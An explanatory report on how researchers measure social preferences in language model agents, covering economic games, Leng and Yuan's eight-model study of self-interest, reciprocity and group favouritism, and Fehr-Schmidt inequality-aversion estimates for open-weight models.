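# Social welfare, reciprocity and group favouritism in language model agents, and whether larger models cooperate more

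## What are social preferences, and how are they tested in a language model?

Social preferences are the ways a person's choices depend on what happens to other people as well as on their own gain. Economists and psychologists measure them with simple games with exact rules, in which each player's choice affects what the others earn, usually in real money. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would keep all the money in some of these games and betray every partner in others. Many people do neither, and decades of experiments have measured how far they depart from self-interest.

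Since about 2023, researchers have run the same games on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have begun to use these models as agents that buy, negotiate and allocate on somebody's behalf, so how a model chooses affects who gains. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, tested eight models and reported that most of them did not choose by self-interest alone. They also reported that as models grew more capable, self-interest fell among OpenAI's GPT models and Mistral's models but rose among Meta's LLaMA models. Whether larger models cooperate more is therefore an open question, and it is hard to answer because "larger" and "cooperate" both have several meanings.

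### How a model plays a game

An LLM agent here is a language model that receives a description of a situation and makes a decision in it. Akata, Schulz and colleagues used a typical procedure in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They turned the payoff table of a two-player game into plain sentences, one for each combination of choices, stating how many points each player would win. The prompt contained these rules, followed by a history of the earlier rounds and a question asking the model to choose Option J or Option F. The model completed the text with a letter. A program then calculated the points, added the round to the history and sent the longer prompt back to the model for the next round, for up to ten rounds. The model's only information about its partner came from this prompt.

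The options are labelled with neutral letters because words like "cooperate" and "betray" might steer the answer. Letters can also bias the answer, so Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, drew them at random from six pairs and shuffled the order of the options. The study covered 25 models and 38 games.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which one is picked. At the temperature Affonso used, the same prompt can produce J in one run and F in the next, so researchers repeat the game rather than rely on one answer. They then calculate the cooperation rate, which is the share of decisions in which a player takes the option that benefits the group or partner but leaves the player worse off. If a model cooperates in 70 of 100 independent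 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 60 to 78 per cent, compared with about 40 to 89 per cent if it cooperates in 7 of 10. Rounds within one game are not independent, since each depends on the last, so ten rounds against one partner provide less information than ten fresh games. Sample size is a particular concern for the newest models, because Affonso gave nine frontier models only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, compared with five for the other sixteen models.

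Human players keep what they earn, but a model's points exist only as text, and it is not obvious what it would mean for the model to want them. Leng and Yuan therefore use "self-interest" and "reciprocity" as labels for statistical regularities in what a model writes, and make no claim about intentions or awareness. In this report, a model's "preference" likewise means only a pattern in its choices.

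The pattern depends on what training a model has had. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. It continues a game prompt with whatever text it predicts is most likely, which might mean choosing a letter or inventing the other player's next move. Post-training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers the question. Developers show it examples of good responses and then train it on human judgements about which responses are better. This process may also push it towards kindness or towards textbook game theory, whether or not the developers intend it to.

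A reasoning model has been further trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate text in which it works towards an answer) before it answers. An ordinary instruction-tuned model has not had this training, but researchers can get a shorter chain of thought from it by asking it to think step by step, as Leng and Yuan did.

### The preferences

Distributional preferences concern how a player values its own payoff relative to the payoffs of others. Someone who decides how to split a bonus with a colleague reveals them. A simple way to write them down is to say that a player picks whatever maximises

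own payoff + *w* × other's payoff,

where *w* is the weight on the other person. A selfish player has *w* = 0. With *w* = 1 the player maximises social welfare, which in these games means nothing grander than the sum of all payoffs. A negative *w* describes someone who will pay to see the other lose. The formula leaves out difference aversion, a preference for more equal outcomes; to capture it, *w* has to change with who is ahead, so that the player gives weight to someone poorer and resents someone richer.

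Direct reciprocity means helping those who helped you and withholding help from those who harmed you. For example, you lend your drill to a neighbour who lent you a ladder last month. Indirect reciprocity extends this to third parties. You might lend the drill to a man you have never dealt with because you have heard that he helps others on your street.

In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than other people. For example, a football fan is more likely to help a stranger with a flat tyre if the stranger is wearing their team's shirt. Members of real groups often share friendships and interests, so psychologists often use minimal groups, which have no past and are formed on an arbitrary basis such as a colour. Favouritism in a minimal group is a label effect, since players know only each other's group label. If players can also see how others behaved earlier,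 any extra favouritism this causes is a history effect.

### The games, and what people do in them

In the dictator game, one player receives 10 points and decides how many to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely self-interested player would give nothing. In Engel's 2011 meta-study, 64 per cent of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28.3 per cent of the money, or nearly 3 points out of 10. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) checked the meta-study and found it robust, with the important exception that people give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player.

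The ultimatum game is the dictator game with a veto for the second player. If the proposer offers 4 points out of 10 and the responder accepts, the proposer earns 6 and the responder earns 4. If the responder refuses, both earn nothing. A responder who cares only about points should accept even 1 point, but in a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, people refused about 16 per cent of positive offers, and proposers offered about 40 per cent of the sum on average. A generous offer may come from fairness or from fear of a refusal, which is a good reason to also run the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse.

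In the trust game, a sender with 10 points may pass some of them to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes, and the receiver decides how much to return. In the human figures that Affonso uses for comparison, senders pass about half their points and receivers return about 37 per cent of the tripled amount. On those averages, a sender who passes 5 points gets back roughly 5.5, slightly more than they gave up.

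The prisoner's dilemma is the game that researchers have used most on language models. Two players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs in Affonso's version:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for partner | 0 for you, 5 for partner |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for partner | 1 for you, 1 for partner |

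If your partner cooperates, you earn 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you earn 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, you earn more points by defecting. Your partner can reason the same way, and two players who follow this logic earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, because your partner may respond to defection by refusing to cooperate later. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another one, and that your partner cooperates until you defect and then always defects. If you always cooperate, your expected total is 3/(1 − *p*) points. If you defect from now on, you get 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. At *p*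 = 0.9, the expected total is 30 points for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

All this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both should defect there. Then nothing that happens in round nine can affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Akata and colleagues and Affonso both tell the models how many rounds there will be, so a model that cooperates in their experiments is departing from the textbook solution. Some people depart from it too. In the human studies that Affonso cites, between 10 and 20 per cent typically still cooperate in the final round.

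The usual human benchmark for single-round games is about 37 per cent cooperation. Affonso takes this figure from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), which pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) found the same rate among University of Nottingham students in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. The students played eight one-shot games with different payoffs and no feedback in between, and cooperated in 2.96 of them on average. But workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, cooperated in 3.91 of the same eight games, or 49 per cent.

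Cooperation rates depend on the payoffs as well as the people playing. Gächter and colleagues found rates from 28 to 64 per cent across the games and subject pools in their two main studies. One of their games has relative incentives similar to those in the table above. In that game, 38 per cent of the students and 40 per cent of the online workers cooperated, as did 53 per cent of a separate group of online workers who played just once.

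Researchers disagree about why payoffs have this effect. Mengel found that risk, meaning the loss you suffer if you cooperate and your partner does not, best explains the differences between one-shot games. In a post for LSE, she concludes that people fail to cooperate mostly because they fear being the "sucker", and much less because they are greedy. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed only the games in her data where mutual cooperation yields the highest combined payoff, and found that the effect of risk was no longer significant (though only 36 games remained, so the test was weak). In their own experiments, the most robust influence was how much more both players earn from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. I would not rely on either explanation for language models, but comparing them with "humans" still requires matching payoffs. A model that cooperates 45 per cent of the time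 is more cooperative than the Nottingham students but less cooperative than the online workers.

A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Four players receive 10 points each and choose how many to put into a common pot; the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20. A player who keeps the 10 while the other three contribute everything ends with 25, and the others get 15 each. People contribute 37.7 per cent of their endowments on average, according to *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies and 711 groups that Affonso cites for this figure. Zelmer found higher contributions where each point in the pot returned more to every member, where players could talk, where groups stayed together and where the instructions had a positive framing. Experienced players contributed less.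 This baseline therefore also depends on the wording and the set-up, and researchers have to choose both when they test an LLM.

The donor game tests indirect reciprocity. A donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 3, and the recipient has no chance to return the favour. In the next round the donor may need help from someone new, who can see what the donor did before. Helping therefore benefits the donor only through reputation, and only if enough people learn of it and act on it.

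Any of these games can test group favouritism if the players are given group labels. In the classic experiments, published in 1971, Tajfel and colleagues sorted schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as a supposed taste for the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky, and asked each boy to divide money between two anonymous others. The boys favoured their own group, and often accepted less money for it in order to widen its lead over the other group. Chen and Li (2009) brought the method into economics and found that people were more charitable and less envious towards members of their own group, and more likely to choose the option with the highest total payoff when paired with one. The size of the effect varies with the game and the measure, so no single figure summarises it. For a language model, the natural measure is the difference in how it treats in-group and out-group partners under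 otherwise identical rules.

### What one choice can mix

Generosity, equality, total welfare and cooperation often go together, but they are not a single trait of niceness. With small changes to the payoffs, a choice that promotes one may no longer promote the others.

An even split in the dictator game is generous and equal, but it doesn't raise total welfare, because the players share 10 points however the dictator divides them. A player could instead be offered either 6 points for itself and 2 for the other player, or 5 for itself and 9 for the other. The second option gives the player 1 point less but raises the total from 8 to 14, while the gap between the players stays at 4. In another choice, the player gets 4 points regardless and decides whether the other gets 4 or 8. Concern for the total favours 8 and concern for equality favours 4, but neither option requires the player to give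 up any points, so the choice doesn't test willingness to sacrifice.

The prisoner's dilemma mixes more motives than most games. If you expect your partner to cooperate, then by cooperating you lose 2 points, give your partner 3 more, raise the total from 5 to 6 and remove a gap of 5. You would have reason to cooperate whether you cared about your partner, the total or equality. If you expect your partner to defect, cooperating still raises the total, from 2 to 5, but it also creates a gap of 5. Someone who cares about the total would cooperate in both cases, while someone who dislikes inequality might cooperate only if they expect their partner to.

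If the partner will cooperate, cooperating is the better choice when 3 + 3*w* exceeds 5, so the weight *w* must be above two thirds. If the partner will defect, 5*w* must exceed 1 + *w*, which only requires a weight above one quarter. Two players with the same concern for others can therefore behave differently because they expect different things. When Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely their partner was to cooperate, the answers correlated with the participants' own choices at 0.48 among students and 0.41 among online workers. In a repeated game, a selfish player may also cooperate to increase its own payoff in later rounds.

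A raw cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of motive, for a person or a model. Researchers learn more by varying the payoffs across many choices and seeing which motive best fits the choices made. Leng and Yuan use a regression to find the best fit.

### What "larger" can mean

Strictly, a model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Some developers publish this number. The LLaMA 3.3 70B model in Affonso's sample, for example, has 70 billion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish theirs for their main commercial models.

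When a company keeps a model's parameter count secret, researchers use its product tier as a proxy for size. Anthropic sells Haiku as its small model, with Sonnet and Opus above it, and OpenAI sells Nano and Mini versions below its full-size models. A flagship very probably has more parameters than the small model sold beside it, but nobody outside the company knows how many more, and the two may also differ in their training. Affonso found more cooperation in Anthropic's higher tiers and called this consistent with cooperation "scaling with model capacity", but it is also consistent with an effect of different post-training.

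People also say "larger" when they mean newer or more capable, that is, better at general benchmarks. A new generation usually brings new data and new post-training, and its small models may well have fewer parameters than the flagship of two years earlier. Capability tends to rise with size within a family, but better training raises it too. A model can also play a game well without cooperating. Akata and colleagues observed that the larger of their five models generally scored more points, with GPT-4 scoring the most, but in the prisoner's dilemma GPT-4 got its points mostly by defecting.

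Finally, a model can use more computation on an answer by reasoning for longer, with no change in its parameters. This may be the easiest difference to isolate, because some developers let users switch reasoning on and off. Affonso's sample includes Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning.

These differences tend to occur together. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and GPT-4o Mini differ in generation and tier, and only GPT-5 Nano is a reasoning model. If the two cooperate at different rates, we cannot tell which difference is responsible. A good test of size would compare models from the same family and generation, with the same post-training and amount of reasoning, that differ only in their published parameter counts. Few comparisons so far come close to this.

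## What did the eight-model study by Leng and Yuan find?

The claim that cooperation changes with model size, in opposite directions for different developers, comes from a single study. Leng and Yuan posted the first version in December 2023. It focused on how closely the behaviour of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, resembled that of human participants. GPT-4 was similar in many respects, but Leng and Yuan reported that it showed more concern for fairness than people do, rewarded helpful acts less readily, and retaliated strongly against harmful ones. They added the comparison of eight models in the October 2024 revision, which is the source of the results below. *Information Systems Research* has since published the work under the title *SUVA*.

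The eight models are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; Meta's LLaMA 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and LLaMA 3 (8 and 70 billion); and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B (7.3 billion) and Mixtral 8x7B (46.7 billion). None of the eight is a reasoning model, and newer models have long since superseded them all. The study is now much more useful for its method and the question it raised than as a description of the models people use.

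### The experiments

Leng and Yuan ask the model to imagine that it is in a laboratory experiment with an anonymous partner, and that it will earn $5 for taking part plus an amount that depends on the decisions made. The model then plays a simplified dictator game, in which it picks one of two fixed pairs of payoffs for itself and the other player instead of dividing a sum freely. They instruct it to reason briefly, step by step, before answering.

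Each payoff is 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. Two options with two payoffs each give 256 combinations, or 240 without the 16 in which the options are identical. Each model is run on every combination five times at a low temperature of 0.2, which makes 1,200 runs per model.

To test group favouritism, Leng and Yuan add a sentence that places the other player in the model's own group or in another one. They create the groups in four ways. Two are minimal groups borrowed from Chen and Li's experiments with people, based on the colour of the slip the model drew from an envelope (maize or blue) or its stated preference for Klee or Kandinsky. The other two are based on whether the players come from the same hometown or went to the same school. Each model makes 9,600 choices across the in-group and out-group versions of all four.

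The reciprocity tests have two rounds. The prompt includes the choice that the other player, A, made in the first round. That choice affected the model's own payoff in the direct version and a third player's in the indirect version. In the second round, the model chooses between the same two options with the roles swapped. For example, A could take 400 points and leave 600 for the other player, or take 600 and leave 200. The model then has the same choice, and A gets what the model leaves.

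Leng and Yuan keep only the 120 payoff pairs in which the option that is better for the other player pays the chooser the same or less. In 48 of these, helping costs the chooser nothing. They measure reciprocity as the probability that the model helps after A has helped, minus the probability that it helps after A has done harm. A model that helps 70 per cent of the time after help and 40 per cent of the time after harm scores 30 percentage points.

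This score combines rewarding and punishing, so a model that only punishes can score as high as one that only rewards. The helpful option also has the same number in both rounds of the prompts, so a model that copied the number of A's choice would get a perfect score for reciprocity, whether A had acted towards the model or towards a third party. Shuffling the options in the second round would separate copying from reciprocity.

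### The regression

To separate the motives behind a choice, Leng and Yuan estimate how well each one predicts a model's choices across all 240 payoff pairs. They code the choice as +1 for option 1 and −1 for option 2, with 0 for the rare run in which the model picks neither. They then code each motive as +1 if it favours option 1, −1 if it favours option 2, and 0 if it favours neither. The regression finds the coefficients that best fit the choices:

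choice = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × self-interest + *b*₂ × competition + *b*₃ × difference aversion + *b*₄ × social welfare + error

In the example above, option 1 gives the other player 600 and the model 400, while option 2 gives the other player 200 and the model 600.

| Motive | What it compares | Option 1 | Option 2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | the model's payoff | 400 | 600 | −1 |
| Competition | the model's payoff minus the other's | −200 | 400 | −1 |
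| Difference aversion | the gap between the payoffs, smaller being better | 200 | 400 | +1 |
| Social welfare | the sum of the payoffs | 1,000 | 800 | +1 |

As an invented example, suppose a model has coefficients of 0.5 for self-interest, 0 for competition, 0.1 for difference aversion and 0.3 for social welfare, with *b*₀ at zero. Its predicted choice is −0.5 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = −0.1. Because the scale runs from −1 to +1, adding 1 and halving the result gives a 45 per cent probability of option 1, the generous option, so the model is slightly more likely to keep more for itself. A second model with 0.3 for self-interest, 0.2 for difference aversion and 0.5 for social welfare has a predicted choice of +0.4, or a 70 per cent chance of taking the generous option.

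The group test adds four more coefficients, which measure how much each motive's weight changes when the other player belongs to the model's own group. If the first model's weight on social welfare rises by 0.2 for an in-group partner and its weight on self-interest falls by 0.1, the prediction becomes −0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = +0.2. The chance that the model chooses the generous option rises from 45 to 60 per cent.

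These coefficients are easy to misread, partly because the codes record only the direction of a difference. Giving up 200 points counts the same as giving up 600, so the regression doesn't measure how much a model would give up to help someone. The social welfare coefficient therefore differs from the weight *w* in the formula for distributional preferences, which depends on the size of the gains and losses.

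Self-interest and social welfare also usually favour the same option. The model's own payoff differs between the options in 192 of the 240 pairs. The option that pays the model more has the higher total payoff in 142 of these, an equal total in 28, and the lower total in only 22. Much of the information about social welfare comes from the other 48 pairs, in which the model earns the same either way and can choose the higher total without reducing its own payoff.

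A player that always takes the larger payoff for itself, and favours the other player only when its own payoff is the same either way, never gives up any of its own payoff. Yet a regression on its choices gives a coefficient of 1 for self-interest, about 0.23 for social welfare and about −0.23 for competition. A modest social welfare coefficient therefore doesn't prove that a player makes sacrifices. A self-interest coefficient below 1 is better evidence, but careless play lowers it too. A player that follows self-interest 70 per cent of the time and chooses at random otherwise has a coefficient of 0.7.

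### What the models chose

Most of the models had self-interest coefficients below 1. Leng and Yuan name LLaMA 3 70B as the exception, with choices close to pure self-interest. Most also leaned moderately towards social welfare, though LLaMA 2 13B did not. Competition had a coefficient near zero in most models, so beating the other player had little effect on their choices. Difference aversion, the preference for equal outcomes, was weaker than self-interest or social welfare across the eight models, but it was considerable in LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral, with coefficients of about 0.4 to 0.5.

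The size comparison is between models in the same family. GPT-4 was less self-interested than GPT-3.5 and put more weight on social welfare, and Mixtral differed from Mistral 7B in the same way. In the LLaMA family, however, self-interest rose with what Leng and Yuan call capacity. They present this as a counterexample to the intuition that larger models give more socially aware responses.

The group labels substantially affected two models. When the other player belonged to the model's own group, the weight on social welfare rose by 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.40 for LLaMA 3 70B, and self-interest fell sharply in both. LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3 8B changed slightly in the same direction. On its own, an increase of 0.40 makes a model 20 percentage points more likely to choose the option with the higher total, and an increase of 0.19 makes it about 10 points more likely. *Audits Help Change a Chatbot's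 Bad Behavior*, a news story from the McCombs School of Business at Leng's university, describes swings of up to 40 percentage points. If that figure comes from the 0.40 coefficient, it is twice the change in the likelihood of any single choice.

These are label effects, but the coefficients combine minimal groups, such as those defined by a blue slip, with groups based on hometown or school. A shared school suggests more of a connection than a shared slip colour.

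All the models except Mistral 7B showed both direct and indirect reciprocity. The two GPT models adjusted their behaviour most. In the LLaMA models and Mixtral, the probability of helping was up to 20 percentage points higher after a helpful act than after a harmful one. Leng and Yuan suggest that Mistral 7B may have lacked the reasoning ability to recognise the intention behind the other player's move.

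People usually respond more strongly to what someone did to them than to what that person did to a stranger. GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3 8B and Mixtral responded about equally to both. Leng and Yuan think training may have left the models without this human tendency. However, the models would also respond equally if they were just copying the option number, so the result is weak evidence about how they treat reputation.

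### What happens when the prompt changes

Leng and Yuan repeated the experiments with several changes to check whether the results depended on one prompt or setting. They did this only for GPT-4, LLaMA 3 70B and Mixtral, the strongest model in each family. The tests therefore show how stable the results are for those three models, but not whether the differences between smaller and larger models would hold under the same changes.

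Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 made little difference. LLaMA 3 70B became marginally more averse to unequal outcomes, and Mixtral became slightly more competitive in the group test.

The coefficients also stayed largely the same when Leng and Yuan varied the imaginary money. They told the models that they had an annual household income of $17,000, $74,202 or $216,056, and varied the value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000. GPT-4 and Mixtral were slightly more self-interested at the lowest income. You could call this stability robustness, but you would also expect it from a model for which the dollar amounts are only words in a prompt. It is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave when real money depends on its decision.

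Leng and Yuan built personas from the people in Chen and Li's experiment, using their age, sex, field of study, history of donating and stated strategy in the game. The demographic details and donation history had no significant effect, but the strategies could change the results a great deal. A model told to earn as much as possible for itself became more self-interested, and one told to choose equal payoffs became more averse to unequal payoffs.

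When Leng and Yuan gave each run the persona of a randomly drawn participant, the overall pattern remained similar, but GPT-4 became more self-interested and LLaMA 3 70B became less so. These two models best represent the contrast between OpenAI and Meta, and they moved closer together, so one sentence about strategy can evidently offset some of the difference between developers.

Leng and Yuan give conflicting accounts of how step-by-step reasoning affected GPT-4, so the direction of the effect is unclear. In their main text, they report that reasoning made GPT-4 and Mixtral more prosocial. In their appendix, they report that it made GPT-4 more self-interested and reduced the weight it placed on social welfare. In both places, they report that reasoning made LLaMA 3 70B more self-focused, which they attribute to more deliberate calculation.

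Removing the step-by-step reasoning also changed the other results. GPT-4 favoured its own group more and reciprocated less. LLaMA 3 70B favoured its own group less and showed more indirect reciprocity, and Mixtral showed more direct and indirect reciprocity. The main comparison used step-by-step reasoning for all eight models, so its results may partly reflect how each model reasons when told to, and could differ without that instruction.

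Leng and Yuan also gave the three models tasks closer to real work. In one, the model leads a team of two at a named company and decides how much of a $1,000 bonus to give a colleague who contributed equally. GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B gave more to a colleague who had helped them before. A shared affiliation had no significant effect on either, although these two models had the strongest group effects in the dictator game. Mixtral divided the bonus in much the same way whatever information it was given about the colleague.

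In another task, a chatbot decides how many free hours to offer a customer after a 24-hour service failure. GPT-4 offered significantly more hours to customers with a link to the company, such as a degree from the chief executive's university. Mixtral also offered them more, by about half a standard deviation, even though it had shown no substantial group effect in the dictator game.

A third task asked the models to set a commission rate for a social media influencer. GPT-4 and Mixtral offered less to influencers who had criticised other brands, which is consistent with indirect reciprocity. LLaMA 3 70B offered these influencers more than newcomers and cut the rate only for those who had criticised its own brand. A model's score in the dictator game therefore poorly predicts how it will treat a colleague, a customer or a business partner.

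### Whether a model's stated reasons predict its choice

Because the models write out their reasoning, Leng and Yuan could also compare that reasoning with the models' choices. They call their framework State-Understanding-Value-Action (SUVA). The state is the prompt, and understanding covers the sentences in which the model restates the situation. Values are only the considerations the model mentions in its text, such as fairness or self-interest, and the action is its final choice.

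Leng and Yuan had GPT-4o, a model outside the main comparison, give every sentence of the models' reasoning one label from a fixed list. A research assistant checked a random sample of 100 pieces of reasoning. Self-interest came up in nearly all the reasoning about the basic dictator game, and in every response from LLaMA 3 8B. Competition came up very rarely.

Leng and Yuan then trained a standard prediction program on the labels and the payoffs, and tested it on new payoff pairs. It predicted between 74 and 98 per cent of the choices correctly, depending on the model and the game. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and game, although Leng and Yuan write that it does so in most cases. The payoffs alone may be enough to predict much of what a mostly self-interested model will do, so you would need to compare these figures with the accuracy from payoffs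 alone to find out how much the stated values add.

Another analysis avoids this problem by comparing runs of the same prompt, which keeps the payoffs constant. In the basic dictator game, both GPT models and both LLaMA 3 models were about 30 percentage points more likely to pick the option better for the other player when their reasoning mentioned social welfare. For Mistral 7B, the difference was about 16 points. Mentions of self-interest lowered this probability by about 15 to 25 points in the GPT models and by about 20 points in LLaMA 3 70B and Mistral 7B.

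In the direct reciprocity game, a mention of returning kindness raised the probability of helping by 16 to 42 percentage points in every model except GPT-4. A mention of returning harm lowered it by about 17 to 20 points, but only in GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B. The GPT-4 results fit the 2023 finding that the model retaliated more readily than it rewarded.

Leng and Yuan argue that these relationships are causal, because runs of the same prompt differ only through chance in generating the text. That argument is fair for the reasoning as a whole, since the model produces its answer from the text before it, but it is less convincing for a single value. A sentence about social welfare usually appears alongside others that favour the same option, and it may only justify a choice the model has already made. Researchers could isolate the effect of one sentence by inserting or deleting it and letting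 the model continue.

### How far the results support a claim about size

Leng and Yuan define greater capacity as "a larger parameter size or a newer version". That definition combines size with model generation. The comparisons within each family look like this:

| Comparison | Difference in parameters | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | unpublished | model generation, including data and training |
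| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 7.3 and 46.7 billion | architecture and release |
| LLaMA 2 13B and 70B | 13 and 70 billion | few, as both belong to one generation |
| LLaMA 3 8B and 70B | 8 and 70 billion | few, as both belong to one generation |
| LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3 70B | none | model generation |

The evidence that self-interest falls with capacity comes from the GPT and Mistral families, each represented by only two models. Two models will almost always differ somewhat, so each family would appear to show a trend even if size had no effect. The size differences are also unclear. OpenAI has not published the parameter counts of these GPT models, and Mixtral processes each token with only some of its parts, using about 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters.

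LLaMA is the only family with models of different sizes within one generation, and it is the one in which self-interest rose. But LLaMA 3 8B is newer than LLaMA 2 70B and has about a ninth of the parameters, so the order of the four LLaMA models by capacity depends on whether you rank them by age or by size.

The 1,200 runs per model make the estimate for each model more precise. The study's error bars show that precision, but not how much two models of the same size might differ because of their training. For a claim about size, the sample is eight models in three families, and later studies have tested many more.

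Leng and Yuan write that higher-capacity models show group effects more often, but this finding also rests on few models, mainly GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B. The best evidence for an effect of size is that LLaMA 3 70B responded much more strongly than LLaMA 3 8B. Yet LLaMA 2 70B, which has as many parameters as LLaMA 3 70B, responded only slightly, so the model generation must matter as well. The difference between the two 70B models supports Leng's advice, reported by McCombs School of Business, that organisations repeat such an audit with every new version of a model. Later experiments with groups have used newer models and other games.

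Leng and Yuan offer hypotheses to explain the opposite trends. GPT and Mistral models may have become less self-interested because developers got better at training them to match human preferences. Meta's training may have made the LLaMA models more goal-oriented and more inclined to maximise their own payoff. Both explanations are plausible, but they attribute both a fall and a rise in self-interest to post-training, which the study does not vary while holding the rest of a model constant. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions would test the explanations more directly.

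Mistakes by weaker models may also explain part of the LLaMA trend. If a model misreads the payoffs or chooses erratically, all its coefficients move towards zero, including the one for self-interest. A more capable successor with the same priorities would make fewer mistakes and so appear more selfish. This may apply to LLaMA 2 13B, the only model without at least a moderate lean towards social welfare. In 72 of the 240 pairs, one option pays both players more. A model that often rejects that option is probably making mistakes, so researchers could compare the error rates of small and large models on these pairs before comparing their motives.

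## Do models give up their own payoff for the benefit of others?

Leng and Yuan found self-interest coefficients below 1 in most of their eight models, but their method could not show how much a model would give up for somebody else. Games in which the model names an amount can show this, and researchers have run several on newer models. The most common result is an even split, which is more than people usually give. But a model may split evenly for several reasons, some of which have little to do with benefiting the other player.

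### Three reasons to give

A player may give money away to raise the total payoff, to make the shares more equal, or out of generosity, just so the other player has more. In the standard dictator game, an even split could come from a preference for equality or from generosity.

*General Social Agents* (2025) separates generosity from other motives with a choice that the economists Charness and Rabin gave to people in 2002. The chooser can keep 600 and leave 400 for the other player, or keep 300 and leave 700. Both options total 1,000, and keeping only 300 widens the gap between the players from 200 to 400, so plain generosity is the only reason to keep 300.

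*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator game in which the recipient gets only 25 cents for each dollar the dictator gives up. If you start with $100 and give up $40, you keep $60, the recipient gets $10, and $30 disappears. You would maximise the total by keeping everything, but to equalise the shares you would give up $80, leaving each of you with $20. Most studies of language models use games that separate these motives less cleanly.

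### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known formula for the equality motive in 1999. With two players, the utility of player 1 is

*U*₁ = *x*₁ − *α* × max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0) − *β* × max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two payoffs. At most one of the subtracted terms is above zero. The parameter *α* measures how much player 1 dislikes being behind, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calls it envy. The parameter *β* measures how much player 1 dislikes being ahead, which economists often call guilt.

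Suppose you keep 8 points out of 10 and give me 2, a gap of 6. If your *β* is 0.6, your utility is 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, so you would have preferred an even split, which is worth 5. If your *β* is 0.3, your utility is 6.2 and you would rather keep the 8. If my *α* is 0.5, my utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. In an ultimatum game I would refuse the offer, because a refusal leaves us both with nothing and a utility of zero.

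Each point a dictator gives away lowers their own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2. The formula therefore predicts an even split when *β* is above one half and no gift when it is below. It never predicts a gift of more than half, because each point beyond the midpoint lowers the giver's payoff and also puts them further behind.

### Estimates for models

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to the choices of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They collected 120 dictator game responses from each of ten models from five developers. In their version the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot, so the dictator still maximises its payoff by offering zero.

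Most of the models offered close to half. Because Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, its offers had no variation from which to estimate its parameters. The table gives the estimates for the other nine models, converted from logarithms. Its columns use the two Greek letters as Fehr and Schmidt do, which is the reverse of how Cook and colleagues use them.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Dislike of being behind (*α*) | Dislike of being ahead (*β*) |
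|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Phi 4 | 14 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 14 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 14 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| People (average) | – | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The human averages come from a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. Cook and colleagues conclude that every model except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are. (It is possible that the two human figures belong the other way round, given the swapped letters, but both are so low that this would not change the comparison.)

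I would not read much into the exact sizes of *α* and *β*, because offers in a dictator game cannot determine them. The offers show only how quickly they become less common below half and how quickly they become less common above it. These two rates are not enough to estimate *α*, *β* and the fitted model's third parameter, which measures random variation. For example, the model would predict the same offers from Phi 4 if its random variation were halved, its *α* lowered from 1.8 to about 0.7, and its *β* lowered from 1.5 to about 1.0. The offers can still show whether *β* is above one half, as it is for most of these models but not for the average person.

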